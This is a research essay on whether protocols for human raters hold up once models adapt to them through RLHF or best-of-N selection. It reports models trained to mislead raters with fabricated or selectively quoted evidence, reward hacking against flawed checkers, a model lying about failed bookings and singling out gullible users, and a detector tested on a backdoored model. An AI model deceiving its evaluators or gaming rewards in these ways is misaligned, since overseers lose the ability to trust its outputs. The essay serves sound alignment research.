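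A study of workplace appraisal comes closer to a rater's situation. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, some expected a reward for matching the true scores, and half heard that a supervisor had already rated the interviewer badly. Accountable raters who knew the supervisor's opinion gave harsher ratings, which were less accurate in their overall level. The researchers had expected accountable raters who did not know the supervisor's opinion to think more carefully and rate more accurately, but they found neither effect.

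The harm appeared as predicted, but the benefit did not. If developers show raters a preliminary verdict from an AI system to save time, that verdict could have the same effect as the supervisor's opinion. Knowing the supervisor's opinion no longer reduced the care raters took when they expected both feedback on their reasons and a reward for accuracy. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) cites a meta-analysis that found similarly uneven results across studies of performance ratings. The effect of accountability depended on whether raters were accountable to a superior or to the person being rated, on what they had to do, and on whether the study took place in a laboratory or a workplace.

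Reviewing every rating would be expensive, so a developer would probably check a random sample. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) tested a very similar setup. Participants learned to make judgments from several cues and had to justify their judgment on randomly chosen trials. The researchers expected this requirement to hurt performance on a task that relied on remembering earlier cases and to improve it on one that required weighing information. In both experiments, it changed neither accuracy nor how people made their judgments.

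Written reasons have done better in at least one study of crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, collected about 10,000 judgments of whether web pages were relevant to search queries, and required some workers to support theirs with an excerpt from the page. The judgments became more reliable, and experienced workers took hardly any longer. The pages they quoted were not changed to suit them. The equivalent for the engineer's letter would be the requirement described earlier, to quote a line from the story that the answer does not already quote.

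Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) is the closest parallel to advice from a fallible machine. Their participants did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Making participants accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, reduced two kinds of error, missing problems that the aid did not report and following its advice when other instruments contradicted it.

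This is encouraging for raters, because a model's argument, like the simulator's aid, is advice that better evidence can contradict. But participants in the simulator could check the aid by looking at another instrument, whereas a rater has to find the better evidence across 4,000 words. The experimenters had also decided in advance when the aid would fail. If it had instead been retrained after each flight on the errors its users missed, its remaining errors would have been the ones that accountable people were least likely to check.

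### Answering for accuracy when conditions change

Most of these experiments lasted a single session. Chang and colleagues ran theirs for ten months, in a forecasting tournament with up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their methods, their accuracy, both or neither. Forecasters held accountable for either or both did better than those held accountable for neither. Those accountable for accuracy beat those accountable for method, and the gap grew over time.

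The researchers had predicted this. Standard practice protects people from common mistakes at first, but they need to experiment when the environment changes, and people who must defend a method have less reason to abandon it. Forecasters who had to justify their methods were better at sharing useful knowledge because they had to put their thinking into words. A developer might therefore want both written reasons, which help other raters, and a score that shows whether those reasons still work.

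Scoring raters requires questions with known answers. A developer can have experts settle a small number of questions without a time limit, mix them in with the rest, and tell raters afterwards how they did. Raters can then learn that a sign they trusted has stopped being reliable, which they would not learn from process accountability. Tetlock and Mellers warn that people can inflate their accuracy scores by answering more easy questions. Raters who can skip tasks could do the same, and the developer would lose ratings on the hard questions where it has no other check.

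The scored answers would also have to come from the current model. The forecasters got feedback from current events, so it always concerned the world they were forecasting. A rater who practises on an older model's wrong answers gets better at spotting that model's misleading answers, but may become more confident about the current model's answers without judging them any better.

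## A worked example of answers adapting to a rating protocol

A small example with made-up numbers shows how much of a rating protocol's benefit can disappear when the model adapts to it. Suppose each of a model's wrong answers relies on one of four surface cues: length, a confident tone, quotations or jargon. The developer then requires raters to justify their ratings in writing. Length and tone now sway raters less, because "it was long" looks weak as a written reason. But raters accept slightly more answers with quotations, which they can copy into the reasons box.

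| Cue in the wrong answer | Accepted, no special instructions | Accepted, justification requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Confident tone | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Quotations | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Jargon | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Average of the four | 0.525 | 0.4125 |
| Highest of the four | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Researchers testing the requirement on fixed items would probably write equal numbers of each kind. The false-positive rate would fall from 0.525 to 0.4125, an improvement of 0.1125, and they could fairly report a success. But training on ratings does not keep the mix even. Before the change, it favours long answers, and raters accept 0.60 of the wrong ones. After re-optimization, the model's wrong answers contain quotations instead, and raters accept 0.55 of them, an improvement of only 0.05.

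Retained benefit is the fall in false positives on re-optimized answers divided by the fall on fixed items, here 0.05 / 0.1125, or 0.44. A value of 1 means that the whole laboratory benefit survived, and a negative value means that the protocol left the developer worse off. (Real models may not switch cues so completely, which is a matter for experiments with models trained to persuade.)

The developer could easily miss the loss. In the first week, the model still writes long answers, so the false-positive rate drops from 0.60 to 0.35, more than twice the improvement on fixed items. Most of this improvement disappears as the model changes, even though the raters follow the protocol just as carefully.

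### When asking for reasons strengthens a cue

Now suppose the requirement helps quotations more, so that raters accept 0.62 of the wrong answers that contain them. The average over fixed items still falls, to 0.43, so the laboratory study looks like a success. But the adaptive model now gets 0.62 of its wrong answers accepted, up from 0.60 before the requirement. The retained benefit is −0.02 / 0.095, or about −0.21.

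The decoy effect, mentioned earlier, is a real case in which needing reasons strengthened a cue. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, had 372 students choose among products. Some expected the class to evaluate their choices and perhaps ask for a justification, while others knew their choices were confidential. Many of the choices included a decoy, which is a clearly worse third option. When choices were confidential, students chose a $2.80 beer 10 percentage points more often if the decoy favoured it than if the decoy favoured its cheaper rival. When students expected to justify their choices, the difference was 34 points. Students also tended to pick middle options, but expecting to justify a choice did not reliably strengthen this tendency. A choice of beer has no correct answer, so the experiment shows only that people who need a reason can rely more on a cue that supplies one.

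Quotations and citations are likely candidates. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of people comparing chatbots that search the web, reports that users preferred answers with more citations. Citations that were irrelevant to the claim helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Users did not have to give reasons for their preferences, but if they had, an irrelevant citation would have been an easy reason to give.

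### The gap between correct and wrong answers

The developer also cares about correct answers. Suppose raters accept the best correct answers 80% of the time, and the requirement lowers this to 70% because some good answers are hard to defend in a sentence or two. The gap in acceptance rates between the best correct answer and the best wrong one shrinks from 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 to 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08. If raters accept the correct fixed items at these same rates, discernment on fixed items falls only from 0.275 to 0.27, so even researchers who measured discernment would see almost no change.

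Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this gap controls training when a checker passes or fails each answer and makes random mistakes. The training method compares several answers to the same question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If w is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η (J / σ) w² (1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the gap, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, training drifts, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. The researchers trained a small model to write Python programs while randomly corrupting the test results, and accuracy on new problems rose or fell with the sign of J as predicted. With half of the answers wrong, cutting the gap from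 0.20 to 0.08 would slow learning by about 60% at the start.

Blanket scepticism can also produce a perfect retained benefit. Subtracting 0.10 from all four cues and from the correct answers gives a retained benefit of 1 but leaves the gap at 0.20. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) similarly points out that a constant error in every score does no harm, since the ranking stays the same.

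In Rad and colleagues' theory, any positive gap, even one of 0.08, eventually leads to full accuracy. But developers stop training at some point, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, concludes that random errors lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. The theory also requires the model to get the question right occasionally, because training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. On a question it never gets right, the model can only learn which wrong answer raters prefer.

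The theory's biggest limitation is that it assumes random mistakes, whereas raters who like quotations repeatedly make the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi find that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show this most clearly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using checkers with deliberate flaws. With a sound checker, accuracy reached about 86%. When the checker also passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and accuracy stalled at about 64%. When the checker instead passed any answer containing "python", the model learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell below 1%.

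Another of their comparisons gives more reason to worry about judging a protocol by its results on fixed items. One checker passed answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and training stalled. The researchers then had it pass near misses on one side only. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models ended up worse, apparently because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

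Human raters may be harder to exploit than these programs because they are inconsistent. Gupta and Joshi note that the model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time, and the cues in the example work about that often. But inconsistency did not protect the raters in Wen and colleagues' study, where the models became more convincing when wrong.

### Choosing among many drafts

A developer can also adapt answers to raters without any training. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N drafts and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that 5% of the wrong drafts on a question would fool a rater, and a protocol halves this to 2.5%. If q is the share of drafts that would fool the rater, the chance that none of N drafts would is (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one would is

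1 − (1 − q)^N

| Drafts | Without the protocol (q = 5%) | With the protocol (q = 2.5%) | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 41% |
| 64 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 17% |
| 256 | more than 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.2% |

With 256 drafts, the benefit has almost vanished. Roughly doubling the number of drafts cancels the effect of halving q, since 130 drafts under the protocol are as likely to include a fooling one as 64 were without it. Retained benefit is a poor measure here. At 64 drafts it is 6.4, the ratio of a 16-point fall to a 2.5-point fall, even though at least one draft would still fool the rater on four questions in five.

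The formula assumes that the drafts are independent and that the selector finds the fooling draft whenever there is one. But drafts from a single model tend to share mistakes, so 64 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent drafts, and a reward model may miss the draft that would have fooled the rater. The formula also simplifies by using one q for every question, whereas *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives each problem its own success rate and averages the results. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that if enough problems have success rates close to zero, the average failure rate falls much more slowly than it does on any one problem. So on a varied set of questions, the chance of finding a fooling draft would probably rise more slowly than in the table.

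The pool may also contain correct drafts. Suppose one draft in ten is correct, raters accept 80% of the correct drafts, and the selector takes the first draft that a rater would accept. Then 64% of the chosen answers are correct without the protocol and 78% with it, however many drafts the model writes. Extra drafts therefore cannot raise the share of correct answers above these figures. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes the same limit for programs that a model rewrites until they pass an imperfect set of tests. So the protocol keeps its benefit when the selector stops at an acceptable answer, but can lose it when the selector keeps looking for the most persuasive one, as a reward model does when it picks the highest score.

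### What happens to over-optimized reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those comparisons. As they optimized answers against a smaller model, through selection or training, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

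For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, α reflects how well the small reward model guides selection at first, and β reflects how quickly that guidance fails. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results from up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with βd replaced by β log d. Gao and colleagues suggest that the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

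Since then, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) has reported the same rise and fall when developers skip the reward model and train directly on comparisons. Correcting for length did not relieve the problem and may have made it worse. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues compare the way selection can backfire to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They show that, under common conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, so it can also improve steadily or decline from the start.

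Collecting fresh ratings as answers change reduces over-optimization but may not eliminate it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected new comparisons on the latest answers in each of four rounds. Over-optimization shrank, but for most methods the gains tailed off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Increasing the number of ratings also brings slow improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000.

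Wolf et al. and Aouad et al. also used a model in place of human raters. The simulated rater in these experiments cannot be wrong, because its preferences define what counts as a good answer. Gao et al. acknowledge that their setup leaves out people who choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Their curves therefore measure the damage from imitating raters badly, whereas the justification requirement in the example is meant to fix the raters' own mistakes.

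### When a protocol should hold

A protocol succeeds on fixed items if it lowers the average acceptance rate of wrong answers, but against adaptive answers it has to lower the highest rate the model can reach. The justification requirement in the example changed how much weight raters gave to each cue. This lowered the average considerably, but quotations became nearly as effective at getting wrong answers accepted as length had been.

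Suppose instead that raters check the facts by looking for the decisive passage in the story, and that this leads them to reject 70% of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, whichever cue the answer uses. The average acceptance rate for wrong answers falls from 0.525 to 0.1575 and the highest from 0.60 to 0.18. The retained benefit is 0.42 / 0.3675, or 1.14. The model gains nothing by switching cues, because the check lowers the acceptance rate for all four by the same proportion.

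Whether such a check also works under selection depends on where it fails. Suppose 5% of drafts fool raters, and two protocols each halve that rate. One makes raters a little more alert, so that on every question 2.5% of drafts fool them. The other gives them a decisive check on half of the questions, where no draft fools them, and no help on the rest, where 5% still do. The two protocols perform equally well on fixed items. With 64 drafts, the chance that at least one would fool the rater is 80% under the alertness protocol and 48% under the decisive check. With 256 drafts, the figures are over 99% and 50%, and the second can't rise any further because no draft fools raters on the half of the questions where the check works.

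So a protocol should keep working where it gives raters a test that a false answer cannot pass, however the model words it. A rater who finds the page where the engineer recognizes the forged handwriting will reject every version of the claim that she was angry.

Some raters may treat a feature such as citations as a surface cue, while others use it to check the answer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions by researchers who could open the cited sources. Unlike the users in *Search Arena*, these raters tended to prefer answers with fewer citations, though from a wider range of sources. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, they also marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list. The effects were modest, and the researchers differed from ordinary users in expertise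 as well as access. A model can also learn to fix a mismatched reference list without getting any more of its answers right.

Where a decisive check is impractical to use every time, occasional use may still help. When Egashira and colleagues switched to a correct checker at every tenth training step, models that had stalled recovered most of the lost accuracy. Preventing a collapse required a correct checker at every second step. In most cases the models kept using the magic word but also learned to solve the sums. The equivalent for raters would be a model that still fills its answers with quotations but is right more often.

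## Raters who judged answers from models trained with RLHF

The worked example used made-up acceptance rates, but Wen and colleagues measured real ones before and after models adapted to training signals that imitated raters. They didn't test a debiasing protocol, so we can't calculate a retained benefit from their results. However, their raters already did several things a protocol would require, such as writing down reasons and looking for errors, and the models still fooled them more often after training.

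### The tasks, the training signals and the raters

The engineer's letter is modeled on the researchers' reading task, which used questions from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long passages. Three to five readers with no time limit had determined the correct option for each question, and the researchers paired it with the wrong option that got the most votes. In the programming task, the model had to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of coding challenges. Its program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

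The researchers ran three experiments with small language models, two on reading and one on programming. In one reading experiment, the reward model was trained to imitate people who had judged arguments about reading passages with no time limit. In the other, it was trained to imitate visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. There were too few ratings to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers watched how raters checked programs. Raters mostly wrote simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The training signal therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude signal correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

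The raters had relevant experience. For reading, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They kept 35 after a practice round, dropping people who made too many mistakes or simply agreed with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students. The raters did not know whether an answer came from the original model or the trained one, and nobody saw the same question twice. Raters had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They rated their confidence in each answer on a five-step scale, and the researchers counted an answer as accepted if that confidence was above 50%.

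### More approval without more accuracy

RLHF barely changed how often the answers were correct, but raters accepted more of them. The error rate in this table counts both wrong answers that raters accepted and correct answers that they rejected.

| Task and training signal | Rise in answers accepted | Raters' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
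| Reading, untimed judges | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only from questions that both models got wrong, so the comparison uses the same questions with different answers. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two reading experiments and for nine of the ten programmers, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people.

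We can also estimate discernment. If half of the reading answers were correct, which is about right, the error rate is the average of F (wrong answers accepted) and 1 − H (correct answers rejected). Then

H − F = 1 − 2 × error rate

In the Chatbot Arena experiment, discernment fell from about 18 points to 4. In the other reading experiment it fell from about 14 points to −17, which would mean that raters accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. Guessing would have given a figure of about zero, and the study doesn't explain why it would be lower, so the drop is better evidence than the exact figure. But if discernment really was negative, Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that another round of training on these raters' verdicts would have made the model less accurate.

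### Careful raters with no time to spare

The raters did not put less effort into judging the trained models. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models. The programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 on each one from the original model, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

The raters had at most 600 seconds in either task, so they would have had almost no spare time for a protocol that works by making people try harder, as accountability partly does. A protocol that changes how raters use their time might have had more effect.

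Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence the payments were $4 and $2, and an unsure verdict paid $2. This rewarded bluffing, since a programmer with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from admitting doubt. The researchers wanted to discourage unsure verdicts, and they warn against treating the confidence figures as probabilities. The bonuses for accuracy did not protect raters from being fooled, but we can't tell whether raters would have done worse without them, because the payments were the same for both models' answers.

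The rating form also had a box for reasons below the verdict. This amounted to a weak justification requirement, but it applied to every rater, so the researchers could not measure its effect. Raters knew about the box from the practice round, which meets the condition that people know before they see the evidence that they will have to explain themselves. It is unclear whether they expected anyone to question their reasons.

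In their written comments, these raters, like those in the worked example, drew their reasons from the answer itself. One rater on the reading task, judging an argument with invented statistics, wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Another accepted a wrong answer because the model had quoted "the evidence needed".

The original model's wrong arguments were often easy to spot. Some cited evidence that had nothing to do with the answer, and at least one began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments stuck to one option, the evidence looked relevant, and the gaps in the logic were harder to see. The model still fabricated evidence, but it also picked out genuine lines from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option. A rater who checks whether quotations are real will catch the fabrications but not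 the selective quoting, which requires knowing what else the passage contains.

Asking raters to consider the opposite could also backfire here, as it did for the students in Sanna and colleagues' study, because training had removed many of the flaws that make objections easy to find.

### Programs that passed the raters' own tests

Running a program can reveal errors that a persuasive presentation hides, but only if the tests trigger them. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a rater's tests, usually three to five, even though those tests weren't used in training. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

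The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled logic, so raters gave up on following the code and relied on tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

A programmer who writes a test is already considering the opposite, because the test checks whether the program is wrong. The raters' tests were weak because their inputs were small and simple. An instruction to try at least one large or awkward input would probably have caught more errors. Retraining the model might not undo that gain. If the training signal also included awkward inputs, it would favour programs that handle them, and such programs are closer to being correct. A model's adaptation seems more likely to help in this way with programs than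 with essays or arguments about a story, because each extra test of a program covers part of what correctness requires.

Wen and colleagues tried an automated detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF model that Wen and colleagues had trained. Although human raters work differently from such a detector, a protocol developed or tested on deliberately planted errors could likewise fail on answers from models trained with RLHF.

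### A reward model that never saw the story

Researchers disagree about how much these results reveal about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and reran part of it. They found that neither reward model was given the story when it scored the reading answers. Each received only the question, the two options and the answering model's argument, so it could not check the argument against the story. It could only score how closely the argument resembled ones that people had liked.

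The model that wrote the answers did not have much more information. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it classified 86 to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. This is a sensible policy when neither the model nor its judge has enough information to determine the answer, because training can then improve only the argument.

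They then gave both models the whole story, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that could take in longer texts. At the same time, they had the model reason before it answered, and they changed the reward model's instructions to distinguish quotations that matched the story from those that did not. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it went from about 52% to about 50%.

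To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues put the shortened stories back and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement. But the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, as it had originally. That pattern must have depended partly on the older model or the older instructions, and they did not have the computing budget to find out which.

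Their rerun has limits too, since it covered only the Chatbot Arena experiment, one of three, and did not include human raters. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which might itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun that experiment and expected its flaws to explain less of the result.

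The original researchers replied that they had used flawed reward models deliberately, to learn what happens to human raters when supervision is poor. They said they had neither prompted their models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They had withheld the story, as earlier research on supervising AI had done, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid them.

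The reply gives a more convincing reason for withholding the story from the reward models than from the model that answers the questions. A rater with three minutes does miss most of the story, but still reads a fifth of it, while the reward models received none. The people whose judgments trained one of the reward models also had no time limit. And the raters' time limit is no reason to hide the story from the model that answers the questions. The paper had also presented its training as standard practice. An appendix lists what each reward model received, and the story is not on the list, but Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper never discusses the omission.

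Their criticism undermines the figures as a forecast. Developers should not expect well-run RLHF to raise the false-positive rate from 41% to 65%, and the true effect could be far smaller, or absent where the model can easily learn to be right. But the criticism doesn't undermine the human results, in which paid, experienced raters accepted about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. How those answers were produced matters less for testing a debiasing protocol, and a protocol that fails on them has not shown that it can cope with optimized answers.

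### When the training signal can see the truth

Both sides' results suggest that a model's incentive to mislead depends on whether its training signal is based on the correct answers. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness instead of imitated ratings, and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and these models misled raters far less often than the ones trained on imitated ratings. Training did not reward them for persuasive explanations, and in the reading task their explanations were often so unconvincing that raters marked themselves unsure.

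*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical paper on raters who see only part of what a model did, contains a general version of the point, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. Let Q be the share of a model's answers that are correct and A the share that raters accept, so that A − Q is the amount by which raters overrate it. If a worse model earns ratings at least as high as a better one, then

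(A_worse − Q_worse) − (A_better − Q_better) ≥ Q_better − Q_worse

Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and another 55%. Raters will score the second as high as the first only if they overrate it by at least 15 points more. A debiasing protocol can therefore work even if raters still overrate models, as long as they don't overrate a persuasive model by so much more than a more accurate one that it makes up for the difference in accuracy. This must hold for every model that training could produce, including ones that don't exist when researchers run their study.

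A model may give false answers even when it has the correct information. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined shopping assistants trained to satisfy customers at the end of a conversation. During training, a larger language model played the customers, who could see the products' prices but had to ask the assistant about everything else. When the assistant's own information showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When it had no information either way, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers' tests suggested that the model had become more indifferent to reporting the facts than confused about them.

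*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained one assistant on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation, and another on ratings they gave after learning how the purchase had turned out. Then 200 people tried the two assistants.

| What people reported | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
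| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediately after the conversation, people could not tell a misleading assistant from an honest one, and it is hard to see what instruction would have helped them. Someone who considered the opposite might have wondered whether the television really had an 8K screen, but only the assistant could have told them. In such cases, the developer has to give raters the evidence.

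Outcomes are one way to do that, where they exist. Another is to show raters the case against an answer along with the case for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users judged AI answers, half of which were wrong. Users who saw both the merits and the flaws of an answer had the lowest false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But if a model writes the list of flaws, training may shape that list too.

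### A few easy targets

Chandna and colleagues accepted that training on people's approval can reward deception, but they focused on paid raters in a standard training process. One of them, Micah Carroll, had already helped show that training on approval can go badly wrong when the approval comes from a chatbot's own users.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something, and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked as if to a therapist about something harmful they wanted to do, and some of them gave better ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. The starting model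 behaved well in nearly all the settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible, so that only 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognize that 2% from what they revealed about themselves. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the researchers left obvious labels such as "gullible" out of the users' descriptions.

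An average can hide such behaviour almost completely. Suppose that raters accept 40% of a model's wrong answers, and that training raises this rate to 90% for the most persuadable 2% of raters but leaves it unchanged for the others. The overall false-positive rate rises to only 41%. If a new protocol then halves the rate for everyone else, the developer sees the overall rate fall from 40% to about 21%, even though the most persuadable raters still accept 90% of wrong answers. A trial may miss the problem entirely, because a random panel of 35 raters, the number in the reading task, has about an even chance of including nobody from that 2%.

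Williams and colleagues looked for the harm with standard tests of flattery and toxic language. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original model. Adding safety training improved the models' scores on such tests but did little to change how they treated susceptible users.

Paid raters are less exposed to this than users are. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters on average. The reading and programming results fit this, since the trained models misled most raters. The exception is a rater who chats with the model before rating it and reveals something about themselves. The subject of a question might also indicate who the rater is, if a developer sends medical questions to doctors and legal ones to lawyers. So a developer who tests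 a protocol should look at results for each rater and each kind of question, not only at the overall rate.

The users in these experiments were simulations, and the researchers had written the instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. Real feedback shows a milder version of the same tension. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over personal decisions or moral judgments. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Training on these ratings would have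 rewarded such conversations, though the study doesn't show that training caused the problem.

Williams and colleagues also tried to fix the training by having another language model read each conversation and veto the harmful ones before they could serve as good examples. Their results come close to showing what happens when a model adapts to a stricter judge. The filter often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of it worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, the filter made lying about failed bookings unrewarding, so the model learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. The filter was worse at recognizing this tactic.

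## A warning that halved a chatbot's persuasive effect

Wen and colleagues did not test whether warning their raters about the models would have helped, but researchers have tested warnings about chatbots in political persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two studies in which 3,208 Americans talked with a language model instructed to change their views. A few sentences of warning beforehand cut the change in their views by about half.

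Participants in the warned groups read that language models "can sound confident and persuasive" but are not always accurate or balanced. They also read that models make honest mistakes, that someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information "in a biased or selective way, emphasizing one side of an issue". The text was the same for every subject and did not describe any particular trick.

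In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model instructed to use facts with some people and emotional appeals with others. Participants answered questions about housing before and after the conversation, mostly on scales from 0 to 100, and the warning reduced their shift towards the model's side by 1.81 points. In the second study, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5, a newer model from xAI. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, and a version that also revealed which side the model would argue reduced it by 3.50. Individually, these two reductions are at the edge of statistical significance, and they do not differ reliably from each other.

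To combine the studies, Orchinik and Rand divided each reduction by the shift among comparable people who saw no warning, then averaged the percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average reduction was 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). They had registered their main analyses of each study in advance.

The halving is less exact than that interval suggests. Unwarned people moved 8.42 points on average, and the average reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of that. The two averages weight the topics differently, so the quarter need not match the halving. But some of the 8.42 points was probably not persuasion, because the model argued against the starting position of everyone who had a clear one, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time anyway. No warning can reduce that part of the shift, so the warning may have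 removed a larger share of the real persuasion than either figure implies.

The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Warned people's trust fell by an extra 0.83 points out of 100, and the interval (from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69) rules out a large drop.

### A persuader that could answer back

These results are better evidence about raters than most of the debiasing experiments, which used printed materials, because a chatbot can answer a sceptical reader's objections. The warning still worked with two companies' models, with both factual and emotional appeals, and on subjects from housing to immigration.

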